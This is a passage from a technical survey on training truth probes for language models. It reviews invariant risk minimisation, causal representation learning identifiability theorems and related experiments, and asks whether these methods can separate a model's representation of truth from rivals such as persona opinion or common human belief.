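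With only one environment, the empty subset passes the test and the procedure returns nothing. The same happens in the example above, because half of the statements in each environment are true, so a rule with no features works equally well in both. If instead 70% of the statements in environment B are true, and the candidates are truth and persona endorsement, the procedure rejects the empty subset and persona endorsement alone. It accepts truth alone, and also both features together with a coefficient of 0 for endorsement, so it returns truth. If common human belief is also a candidate, it passes on its own too. The subsets {truth} and {common human belief} share no features, so the procedure returns nothing.

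### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs a short list of meaningful features, because the number of subsets doubles with each one. An activation has thousands of entries, and a single entry may mean nothing by itself. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, learns the feature as well as the classifier. If *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*, the method solves the following problem:

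minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*, provided that *w* is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

Without the condition, this is ordinary training on pooled data. The condition is difficult to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty in a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ { *R*ᵉ(Φ) + *λ* × [slope of *R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ) at *w* = 1]² }

Φ(*X*) is now the probe's entire output, *w* is a number that multiplies it, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If the output already has the best scale for an environment, a small change in *w* does not reduce the loss, so the slope is zero.

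In the worked example, regressing the pooled data on persona endorsement gives a coefficient of 0.5, which is too small for environment A and too large for B. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope is 0.5² − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.15 in A and 0.5² − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.15 in B, so the penalty is positive. For truth, with a coefficient of 1, the slope is 1² − 1 × 1 = 0 in both environments.

Ordinary training would also select truth in this example, because truth predicts the labels perfectly. The method is useful when the stable feature predicts the labels less accurately than an unstable one. Arjovsky and colleagues built such a case from pictures of handwritten digits. The label recorded whether the digit was 5 or higher, but they flipped it at random a quarter of the time, so the digit's shape could predict it with at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured each picture red or green. The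 colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A truth feature could be in the same position as the digit's shape. If a model is wrong about many of the facts, its own judgement may predict the labels less well than a well-informed persona's opinion does.

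For truth probes, the argument from invariance has three premises:

1. The truth feature has the same relation to the truth label in every environment.
2. Every rival feature has a relation to that label that changes between environments.
3. The training method can find the features with a stable relation, using the environments available.

If all three hold, the method finds truth. Each of them is open to objection.

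### The need for a label

The test checks whether a feature predicts the label in the same way in every environment, so which features pass depends on the choice of label. Suppose researchers keep the same two environments but label each statement by whether the persona endorses it. Persona endorsement then has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while the coefficient for truth falls from 0.8 in one to 0.2 in the other, so the test now singles out the persona's opinion. Invariance can help a labelled method generalise, but it cannot replace labels.

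The labels also come from people. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a student argues that most supervised learning predicts human annotations. If annotators judge inputs in much the same way everywhere, the relation between input and annotation will be stable. For truth probes, the most stable relation may therefore be between the label and what annotators believe, including their mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 5% of the statements in every environment. Truth then has a coefficient of 0.9 throughout, and the annotators' belief has a coefficient of 1. Both are invariant, but belief predicts the labels with less error, so invariant risk minimisation selects it. Christiano and colleagues described the same bias towards a "human simulator".

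A model's truth feature can even fail the test. If the model is right about 95% of geography statements but only 75% of medical ones, the coefficient for its own judgement is 0.9 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Peters and colleagues rule out interventions on the label for a related reason, since changing how the label depends on its causes removes the stable relation that the method relies on. Topics of unequal difficulty are therefore poor environments, but changing the persona while keeping the same statements avoids this problem, provided that the model's own judgement stays the same.

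*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Norman and Meir, 2025) proposes a definition of invariance that uses no labels and requires only that a feature have the same distribution in every environment. Its linear method, principal invariant component analysis, finds the direction of greatest variance that meets this requirement. The method recovered the stable component in artificial data, but the requirement is too weak to separate truth from competing features. In the worked example, the nurse and the astrologer each endorse half of the statements, so persona endorsement is +1 half of the time in both environments and meets the requirement.

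Requiring a feature to have the same distribution in every environment can also exclude truth itself. If 50% of the statements are true in one environment and 70% in another, the distribution of truth differs between them, so truth fails the requirement. Arjovsky and colleagues raised this objection to earlier methods that match distributions. In their example, a cause *X*₁ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, so matching distributions would exclude it, even though the best coefficient for predicting *Y* from it is 1 in both.

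### Rivals that do not vary

In the worked example, common human belief remains a candidate because neither environment separates it from truth. This limitation is general. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that 30 earlier results about recovering hidden variables are special cases of one theorem. The theorem requires the variables outside the invariant part to vary enough that no function depending on them is invariant. They also show that the hidden variables cannot be identified when this condition fails.

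When several invariant features survive, invariant risk minimisation chooses the one with the lowest training error, which may be the wrong one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, construct a case with two features that each predict the label by the same rule in every environment. One predictor always has a loss of 0.47, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09*θ*, where *θ* varies by environment from −1/6 to 1/3. If *θ* is negative in all the training environments, the method chooses the second predictor, which does worse than the first wherever *θ* is positive. The method could choose a probe for common human belief in the same way if people are better informed than the model about the training statements.

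Adding environments helps only if the relation between truth and the feature to be excluded differs across them. To exclude common human belief, researchers would need statements that most people get wrong, labeled by specialists. If people are right about only 20% of these, the coefficient for common belief falls from 1 to −0.6. This works for known misconceptions but not for mistakes that specialists share with everyone else, because nobody can label those.

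New environments may also differ in ways that the training environments did not. Kamath and colleagues studied when an invariance found in a few environments extends to the rest. They showed that almost any two environments are enough if inputs and labels take finitely many values, a few numbers describe each environment, and every probability in the data is an analytic function of those numbers (a very strong form of smoothness). If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments can be insufficient. In the coloured-digit problem, one number describes each environment, which is how often the colour matches the label. Personas, languages and topics have no description that simple, so it is unclear whether the two-environment result applies to them.

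### Too few environments

Even if every rival varies, a small number of environments may not exclude combinations of rivals. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove this for data in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have one that changes across environments. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization recovers the predictor that uses only the stable features if and only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that also uses unstable features satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower training error.

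This can happen with only two rivals. Suppose that persona endorsement agrees with truth on 90% of items in environment A and 60% in B, while plausibility agrees on 60% in A and 90% in B. Suppose also that the two are independent given an item's truth value. Each fails the test alone, but their sum passes. The sum is +2 when both features are +1, 0 when they differ, and −2 when both are −1.

| Environment | Sum is +2, given a true statement | Sum is 0 | Sum is −2 |
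|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

For false statements the figures are the same with the signs reversed, so the sum has the same relation to truth in both environments. Guessing "true" when the sum is positive, "false" when it is negative and at random when it is zero gives 75% accuracy. If the model's own judgement were right only 70% of the time, the sum would be more accurate. A third environment in which both rivals agree with truth on 60% of items would show that the sum's relation to truth is not invariant, because the probability of +2 for a true statement would fall to 0.36.

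Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more unstable dimensions than environments. If each of the eight rivals described earlier took up one dimension and varied, Rosenfeld and colleagues' result would require at least nine environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a more demanding sufficient condition for the linear case. For a probe that uses a single direction, it requires about twice as many environments as there are numbers in the activation, which would mean thousands. But they also observed that two environments were often enough in practice, as with the coloured digits, where colour is the only unstable feature.

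Nonlinear predictors can also fail in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only stable features on almost all of the training data and unstable features everywhere else. It passes the penalised test almost perfectly. In environments sufficiently unlike the training ones, however, it behaves like an ordinary predictor, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the unstable features' relation to the label reverses. Unlike a linear probe, a more flexible probe could switch between features in this way.

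The practical version of the method has a further weakness. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the error, and a predictor can pass this check while the average label for a given output still changes between environments. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with an abstract version of the digit problem, in which shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. They then calculated each method's loss in an environment where colour matches only 10% of the time:

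| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Exact invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The version with the large penalty relied on colour even more than ordinary training did. Its solution stayed the same no matter how many environments were added in which colour matched the label more than 72% of the time. But when the researchers trained neural networks on actual coloured digits, IRMv1 did only about as badly as ordinary training.

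Limited data also cause problems, because even a truly stable feature correlates slightly differently with the label in each environment's sample. Kamath and colleagues changed the rate at which shape disagreed with the label from 25% in all three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour. When they required exact invariance to rescaling, the only predictor left always output zero. A softer penalty avoids this, but there is no established way to choose its weight without data from the test environment.

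### Paired texts without labels

Another approach keeps the label-free aim by comparing two versions of the same item. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyse a common way of training image models. A program alters a picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the model learns to give both versions the same representation. The analysis divides the hidden factors behind a picture into content *c*, which the alteration preserves, and style *s*, which it may change:

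original: *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*)  altered version: *x*′ = *f*(*c*, *s*′)

The function *f* is smooth and invertible, so it loses no information, and every style factor has some chance of changing. Training rewards representations that match within each pair and vary between pairs. Without the reward for variety, the model could give every picture the same representation. Under these and some further conditions, the learned representation contains all of the content and none of the style.

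For a language model, the pairs could be the same statement in two wordings or under two personas. This would remove the wording or the persona from the representation without requiring truth labels. The representation would still contain everything the two versions share, including the statement's topic, the names in it and what most people think of it, as well as whether it is true.

The theorem recovers the block only up to an invertible mapping, so it does not identify which part of the block represents truth. Suppose the block contains one number *t* for truth and one number *u* for topic. The representations (*t*, *u*) and (*t* + *u*, *t* − *u*) contain the same information and both match perfectly across every pair, so the training does not distinguish them. The theory also assumes that the hidden factors vary continuously, but a statement is usually either true or false. Von Kügelgen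 and colleagues nevertheless expect their results to hold more broadly.

Different kinds of pairs can narrow the block. In the framework of Yao and colleagues, each known invariance identifies its own block, and an invariance that covers a single variable isolates that variable. Isolating truth would require pairs that share only their truth value. "Paris is in France" and "7 is a prime number" are both true and differ in topic, but they are also both widely believed. Someone must also know that both statements are true in order to pair them, so the method needs labels again. Von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly describe the choice of alterations to images as arguably a form of weak supervision.

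### A direct trial on truth probes

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, and elsewhere added an invariance requirement to a truth probe. Their method, VINC-S, uses contrast pairs in several paraphrases. It searches for a direction *w* of length 1 that maximises

*α* × confidence + *β* × invariance + *γ* × consistency + *σ* × supervision

where the four weights are zero or positive. Confidence (widely spread scores) and consistency (opposite scores for "Yes" and "No") are the two properties that PCA on contrast pairs already rewards, and the team computed both after averaging over paraphrases. Invariance is minus the average variance between paraphrases of the same text, so it is highest when all paraphrases get the same score. Supervision is high when labelled true and false statements have very different average scores.

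Each term can be written as *w*ᵀ*Aw*, where *A* is a matrix computed from the activations, and so can the weighted sum, using a single combined matrix. The best direction is the eigenvector of that combined matrix with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The solution is therefore exact and does not depend on random starting weights, unlike that of contrast-consistent search. Both methods needed labelled examples to determine which end of the direction meant "true".

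The test of VINC-S used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Probes trained on Alice's contexts were tested on harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best settings of VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means, which uses only the supervision term, and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs. This comparison favours VINC-S because its figure comes from the best of many combinations of weights.

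The team judged the project's empirical work "largely unsuccessful". Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most, and the consistency term made results worse on average across layers. The team had expected confidence to be unhelpful because it had no theoretical justification, but it turned out to be important. One limitation was that the probes used activations from a position in the text that the models' fine-tuning had not covered.

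The disappointing result is consistent with the theory. The paraphrases varied only the wording, but the main rivals to truth in this test were Alice's opinion and the answer the prompt called for. In Alice's contexts, both matched the truth, so no set of paraphrases could have separated the three. The trial is evidence that paraphrasing alone adds little, but it did not test training environments that vary the persona.

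### Personas and languages as environments

David Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, has since proposed a broader use of invariance. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that a language model's probabilities are a poor guide to truth, because unlikely events happen every day and people often repeat falsehoods. Repeating "The capital of France is Berlin" in the training data would make a model more likely to output it, but a person would believe it only if independent sources such as newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias agreed. The proposal draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined objective facts as those that stay the same under all admissible transformations, meaning all relevant changes of perspective or circumstance.

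For a language model, the environments would be the contexts in which somebody asks a question, such as a persona, a discipline, a framing or a language. The suggested procedure works on the model's answers instead of its activations:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives, with its reasoning if possible.
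3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and use that as the final answer. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.
4. Optionally, train the model on the result.

For example, a model could consider a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. This differs from taking a majority vote among repeated answers to one prompt, because the context changes each time. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there was limited evidence that invariant risk minimisation worked better than ordinary training, but suggests that language models may offer a better opportunity. A label contains very little information, whereas written reasoning can reveal that a model identified a waterbird only by the water behind it, if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper only sketches the procedure and reports no experiments with it.

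Choosing the environments is also a problem. Nozick held that nobody can know in advance which transformations are admissible, and that scientists discover them together with the facts. If the perspectives include a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, the answers will disagree about whether the Earth circles the Sun, and the procedure will discard a truth. Leaving the astronomer out requires judging which perspectives are reliable, and people would normally base that judgement on what they already believe.

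Lopez-Paz also warns that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can expose errors caused by a particular framing, but not errors found throughout the training corpus. If texts in every language and discipline repeat the same misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer from every perspective, and the procedure will accept it. Detecting such errors would require environments from outside the model, and the paper suggests other models, retrieved documents and real-world experiments. Other models help only to the extent that their training data lack the same mistakes.

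## What identifiability theorems require of interventions

Invariance methods look for features that stay the same when the context changes. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, also uses what changes. It assumes that hidden factors produced the data and tries to recover each one separately by comparing data from before and after an intervention. If this worked on a language model, it would separate truth, plausibility and the persona's outlook. Several theorems give conditions under which such recovery is possible, but prompts only partly meet them.

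The hidden factors are numbers *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, which may influence one another. A mixing function *g* turns them into the observed data, *x* = *g*(*z*). Researchers observe *x*, such as a picture or an activation, but not the factors or *g*. The factors are identifiable if every combination of factors and mixing function that fits the data has the same factors, apart from their order and scale. Researchers cannot determine order or scale from the data because the factors have no natural numbering or units.

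### Why observed data are not enough

Suppose that activations depend on two hidden factors, truth *t* and plausibility *u*. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each follow a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, independently of the other. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

*a* = (*t* + *u*)/√2  *b* = (*u* − *t*)/√2

Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is the average of (*u*² − *t*²)/2, which is 0, and for bell curves this makes them independent. So *a* and *b* have the same joint distribution as *t* and *u*. A mixing function that undoes the rotation and then applies *g* produces the same activations from *a* and *b*. Every other angle of rotation gives another solution, so no amount of data can show whether the hidden factors are truth and plausibility or two equal blends of them.

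Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that no label-free method can be guaranteed to separate hidden factors without further assumptions about the data or the mixing. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) point out in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* that this holds even when the factors are independent, a simpler case than when they influence one another. Continuous distributions other than the bell curve do not help if the mixing function can be nonlinear, because each factor can be stretched into a bell curve, rotated with the others and stretched back. A label-free method may still return the right factors, but a good fit to the data is not evidence that it has.

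### How an intervention breaks the tie

Suppose researchers can hold truth at *t* = 1 while plausibility, *u*, varies as before. The blends become *a* = (1 + *u*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − 1)/√2. Both still vary, so researchers who know that the intervention fixed one factor can reject *a* and *b*.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each *x* into estimated factors *ẑ* and then reconstructs *x* from them. The proof has two steps:

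1. If the mixing function and the reconstruction are both polynomials of the same degree, each estimated factor must be a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. With one factor and degree two, for example, *ẑ* and *ẑ*² must both be polynomials in *z* of degree two at most. If *ẑ* contained *z*², then *ẑ*² would contain *z*⁴, so *ẑ* can only be linear in *z*.
2. The researchers then require one estimated factor to be constant throughout the intervened data. The factor they fixed is constant there, but the others vary, so their weights in that sum must be zero. The estimate is therefore the fixed factor, up to shift and scale.

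The researchers don't need to know which factor the intervention fixed or at what value, but the result depends on the kind of intervention. A *do* intervention, the kind used in this proof, sets a factor to a constant. A perfect (or hard) intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes but may leave it random. An imperfect (or soft) intervention changes how a factor depends on its causes without removing the dependence. For perfect interventions in general, and for some imperfect ones, Ahuja and colleagues prove only that the estimates separate into blocks, and factors within a block may remain mixed.

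Their *do* theorem also covers selection, such as keeping only pictures with one background colour. Keeping only true statements would therefore count as fixing truth, provided that the other factors still varied freely. But if all the true statements in the collection are also widely believed, common belief is constant too, and every blend of truth and common belief passes the test.

### More general mixing functions

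Nobody knows whether a language model's mixing function is a polynomial. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and any causal relations between the factors. For two factors, its theorem requires ordinary data, one perfect intervention on each factor, and the assumption that the original and altered distributions do not happen to match in a way that hides the difference. For more factors, it uses two different perfect interventions on each. Researchers need not know which factor an intervention targets, but they must know which two datasets share a target. Varıcı and colleagues removed that requirement for cases where ordinary data are also available. To separate truth from eight rivals, these theorems would require 18 intervened datasets, two for each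 of the nine factors.

Imperfect interventions are not enough for identification in this setting. Suppose plausibility *u* depends partly on truth *t*, so that *u* = *t* + *s*, where *s* is everything else that makes a wording likely. An intervention that only widens the spread of *s* changes plausibility without removing its dependence on truth. The data then fit two descriptions equally well, one with factors *t* and *u* and the other with factors *t* and *s*. Both describe the intervention as a change to a single factor.

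In simulations with two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted models that assumed different causal structures and intervention targets. The model with the correct assumptions usually fitted new data best, and only that model recovered the factors. They also proved that interventions with unknown targets cannot determine the factors' order or their scale, which includes any smooth one-to-one rescaling, such as replacing a factor x with x³ + x.

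### Changing several factors at once

A change of prompt rarely affects only one factor. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, allow each environment to change an unknown set of factors, but they require the mixing to be linear. Their main condition concerns a table that has a row for each factor and a column for each environment, with 1 where the environment changes the factor:

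| Factor | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's outlook | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plausibility | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The theorem requires that no row of the table be a weighted sum of the others. This table meets that condition, even though every prompt changes two factors. If the prompts only ever changed the persona's outlook and the tone together, the rows for those two factors would be identical and the condition would fail. With hard interventions and some further conditions, the theorem guarantees that each factor can be recovered up to order and scale. With soft interventions, each recovered factor may still be linearly mixed with the factors that influence it, directly or indirectly.

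*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) shows why changing several factors at once can work, using an example with three related factors and three environments. Each environment sets a different pair of factors to constants, so only one factor varies, but after linear mixing all three observed numbers vary. The method therefore searches for the representation in which the fewest coordinates vary. It works if, for any two factors, some environment fixes the first but not the second and another does the reverse. When researchers can choose the interventions freely, about 20 environments could meet this condition for 1,000 factors, whereas changing one factor at a time would take 1,000.

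All of these theorems assume unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove error bounds for limited samples, again with linear mixing and unknown sets of targets. Each factor contributes one direction to the data, and an intervention turns off some of the factors. If factors 1 and 2 remain in one environment, the data lie in the plane spanned by their two directions. If factors 1 and 3 remain in another, the data lie in a different plane, and the two planes meet along factor 1's direction. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. The error in the estimated directions shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. But the method assumes that an intervention completely removes a factor's variation, and that only the factors contribute to the data.

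### Concepts from filtered datasets

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) aims to recover a few chosen concepts and leave the rest of the hidden space unidentified. Recovering every factor behind a language model's text would be a huge task, and most of those factors would be irrelevant to truth. Of these results, the paper's theorem is also the closest to how researchers build datasets for truth probes.

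In this framework, a concept is a linear map on the hidden factors. The simplest kind, an atomic concept, is a direction *a*, and its value for an item with hidden factors *z* is *a · z*. Redness might be one atomic concept and size another, and "small dark red objects" combines a value of each. The concepts are linear in the hidden space, but the mixing function that turns this space into data can be any differentiable function that never gives two different inputs the same output.

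The data consist of a base collection and several filtered versions of it. A filter for value *b* of a concept keeps items whose score is close to *b*, with some noise. If *p*(*z*) is the base distribution, the filtered distribution is proportional to

*p*(*z*) × exp(−(*b* − *a · z*)² / 2*σ*²)

where *σ*² measures how imprecise the filter is. A filter is not an intervention. Keeping only true statements also makes the collection more plausible if true statements tend to be plausible, because selection carries along whatever is correlated with truth. The theorem allows this, since it makes almost no assumptions about the base distribution.

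To recover *n* atomic concepts, the theorem needs at least *n* + 2 datasets, namely the base collection and *n* + 1 filtered ones. For 5 concepts in a hidden space of 1,000 dimensions, that is 7 datasets, whereas most earlier theorems would need about 1,000. For truth *t* and plausibility *u*, four datasets suffice:

| Dataset | Filter on truth | Filter on plausibility | Log-odds against the base collection |
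|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | true (+1) | none | −½*t*² + *t* |
| 2 | none | plausible (+1) | −½*u*² + *u* |
| 3 | false (−1) | implausible (−1) | −½*t*² − ½*u*² − *t* − *u* |

The last column, derived from the filter's formula, is the logarithm of how much more common an item is in the filtered dataset than in the base collection, leaving out constants and setting *σ*² to 1. Anyone with enough data can estimate these log-odds by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, without knowing *t* or *u*.

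Suppose different concepts, *t*′ and *u*′, fit the same four datasets. The log-odds depend only on the data, so they must be the same whether computed from *t* and *u* or from *t*′ and *u*′. Dataset 1 therefore implies that *t*′ depends only on *t*, and dataset 2 implies that *u*′ depends only on *u*. Adding the log-odds of datasets 1 and 2 and subtracting those of dataset 3 cancels the squares and leaves 2*t* + 2*u*, so *t*′ + *u*′ must equal *t* + *u* up to a constant and a change of scale. If *t* changes while *u* stays fixed, *t*′ must change in proportion, so *t*′ is the same concept as *t* up to shift and scale. The general proof also equates the log-odds, then takes derivatives and solves the resulting linear equations.

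Two diversity conditions make those equations solvable. One requires the pattern of filters to have rank *n*, meaning that no concept's pattern is a weighted sum of the others'. It also requires the filter values to vary enough that the squares can cancel, as they do here, without cancelling any concept's linear term. The other requires that, for every ordered pair of concepts, some dataset filters on the first but not the second. If every filter selected statements that were both true and plausible, or both false and implausible, both conditions would fail, and the rotated factors *a* and *b* from the earlier example would fit the datasets equally well.

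The theorem recovers whatever the filter selected for, which may be the annotators' belief if the labels come from humans. With a single concept, the procedure is close to ordinary probing with labels, because the log-odds between the "true" and "false" datasets are proportional to the concept, up to a constant. The theorem adds a list of the further datasets needed to separate that concept from others.

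Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden dimensions. The average correlation between recovered and actual concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

### Steering on TruthfulQA

The same paper includes an experiment on truthfulness in a language model that doesn't use the recovery procedure. Rajendran and colleagues assume that the trained model already represents truth linearly, and ask how best to steer the model along that representation. They use the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the TruthfulQA benchmark.

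They start from a technique called inference-time intervention. It takes pairs of true and false answers to the same questions, averages the differences between their activations, and adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it is answering. Their theory suggests why the average is a good choice. Each difference contains a step along the truth direction plus unrelated variation, which should cancel across many diverse pairs. Their version gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current question.

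| Direction added | Multiple-choice accuracy | Change in the model's output distribution (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Weighted average difference | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The weighted version gained 3.8 percentage points over the unmodified model, but it also changed the model's output distribution the most. Rajendran and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. The result is weak evidence that the direction represents truth alone, because averaging cancels only differences that vary from pair to pair. In many TruthfulQA pairs, the false answer is a popular misconception, so the average would point away from common belief as well as towards truth.

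### Text as a source of hidden factors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, object that Rajendran and colleagues treat text as continuous and assume that it determines the hidden concepts exactly. Words are discrete, and a sentence may not reveal its writer's intent, since an honest writer and a liar can use the same words. Liu and colleagues instead use discrete concepts and require only that the text nearly determines them. They show that if a model predicts the next token well, its final-layer activations are approximately a linear function of log *P*(concepts | text), the log-probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts given the text so far.

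This helps explain why linear probes work, but the linear function is unknown. In a follow-up paper, *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that undoing the function without labels is ill-posed, because many solutions produce the same activations. They add the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one text. The theory also leaves open whether the concepts include truth or only the writer's outlook.

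### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not in every concept, and subtracts one text's activation from the other's. If the model represents concepts linearly, each difference is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept that changed. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences using as few concept changes as possible.

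Suppose some pairs change only truth and others change only tone. Written as (truth, tone), the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one non-zero entry each. In the blended coordinates (truth + tone, truth − tone), they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with two each. The preference for few changes therefore selects truth and tone over the blends. The theorem guarantees this, up to order and scale, under four conditions:

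- The model represents concepts linearly.
- The concepts that vary have linearly independent directions.
- No concept is tied to another. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Yes-or-no concepts break the last condition, which can reverse the result. Suppose truth and tone each change by exactly +1 or −1 when they change. For pairs that change both, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the blended coordinates, which have fewer non-zero entries. If more than half of the pairs change both concepts, the method selects the blends instead of the separate concepts.

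The researchers tested the method on several datasets, including TruthfulQA, by measuring how strongly the recovered directions correlated with the concept labels, where 1 is perfect. On the final layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the method scored 0.76 for TruthfulQA, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for ordinary sparse autoencoders and 0.78 for a linear probe trained with labels. On a dataset of translations with two correlated kinds of language change, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for the ordinary autoencoders. But the researchers treated TruthfulQA as having a single varying concept, so the TruthfulQA test measured agreement with the benchmark's labels and did not require the method to separate truth from a rival concept.

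### How prompts compare with the assumptions

None of these studies has carried out the full procedure for truth in a language model, which would mean varying truth and its rivals, recovering them as separate factors and confirming that one of them is truth. The TruthfulQA experiments come closest, and both start from pairs of answers that people had already marked as true or false. The main theorems would require the following:

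| Theorem | Mixing function | Changes required | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | One *do* intervention per factor | Each factor, up to order, shift and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth and invertible | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Each factor, up to order and smooth rescaling |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Hard interventions on sufficiently varied sets of factors | Each factor, up to order and scale |
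| Rajendran and colleagues | Differentiable, with no two inputs giving the same output | *n* + 1 filtered datasets and a base collection | The *n* chosen concepts, up to order, shift and scale |
| Joshi and colleagues | Linear | Pairs that differ in varied sets of concepts | The concepts that vary, up to order and scale |

A persona prompt changes many things at once. Telling a model to write as an astrologer changes the opinions it should express, the vocabulary, the tone and the likely next word. The theorems for interventions with several targets can still apply if other prompts change those factors in different combinations. For example, one prompt could describe a character's private belief without asking for a style, and another could ask for the style without the belief.

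Most persona prompts are also soft interventions. Switching from the nurse to the astrologer in the earlier example weakens the link between truth and the persona's opinion without cutting it. With linear mixing, the theorem of Varici and colleagues would then allow the variable recovered for opinion to be partly mixed with truth. A hard intervention would assign opinions at random, as Farquhar and colleagues did in prompts that reported Alice's opinion of a film review. Prompts that mention an opinion therefore fit the strongest theorems better than prompts that describe a character.

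Researchers choose the wording of a prompt, but they do not know which internal factors it changes. Most of these theorems allow such unknown targets. A bigger problem is that the theorems require the changes to be varied enough, which nobody can check directly when the factors are hidden. Some theorems also require researchers to know the number of factors in advance.

The theorems on interventions and filters also assume that the mixing function is the same in every environment. But a long persona description might change the direction along which the model stores truth. Suppose the model stores truth along (1, 0) under an ordinary prompt and along (0, 1) under a persona prompt. Researchers who assumed a fixed mixing function would find two factors and conclude that the persona prompt had held the first constant and let the second vary. They could avoid this mistake by treating each feature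 of the prompt as another hidden factor, but they would then have more factors to separate and would need more environments.

Many of the theorems also require the factors to vary independently enough that all combinations of their values can occur. If the factors are truth and common belief, the data must include true statements that most people reject and false statements that most people accept. The usual datasets contain few of either.

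Even a perfect recovery would return a list of unnamed factors. Interventions with unknown targets cannot determine the order of the factors, so collecting more environments of the same kind would not reveal which one is truth. Joshi and colleagues suggest steering along each recovered direction and reading the model's output to see what changed. For truth, this works only if a person can tell a truer answer from a more widely accepted one. Choosing among a few candidates is still a much smaller task than training a probe from scratch, which requires fitting thousands of weights. If truth and common belief are the only candidates left, a few questions on which they disagree could show which is which, provided somebody knows the answers.

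## Building contexts in which truth and its rivals disagree

The identifiability theorems require truth and its rivals to vary in different combinations. A simpler version of this rule applies to probes trained with labels. Researchers can conclude that a probe reads truth instead of a rival feature only if the two disagree somewhere in the data. Training can favor truth over the rival when they disagree in the training data, and disagreement in the test data shows which one the probe follows.

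### The correlation between truth and the prescribed answer

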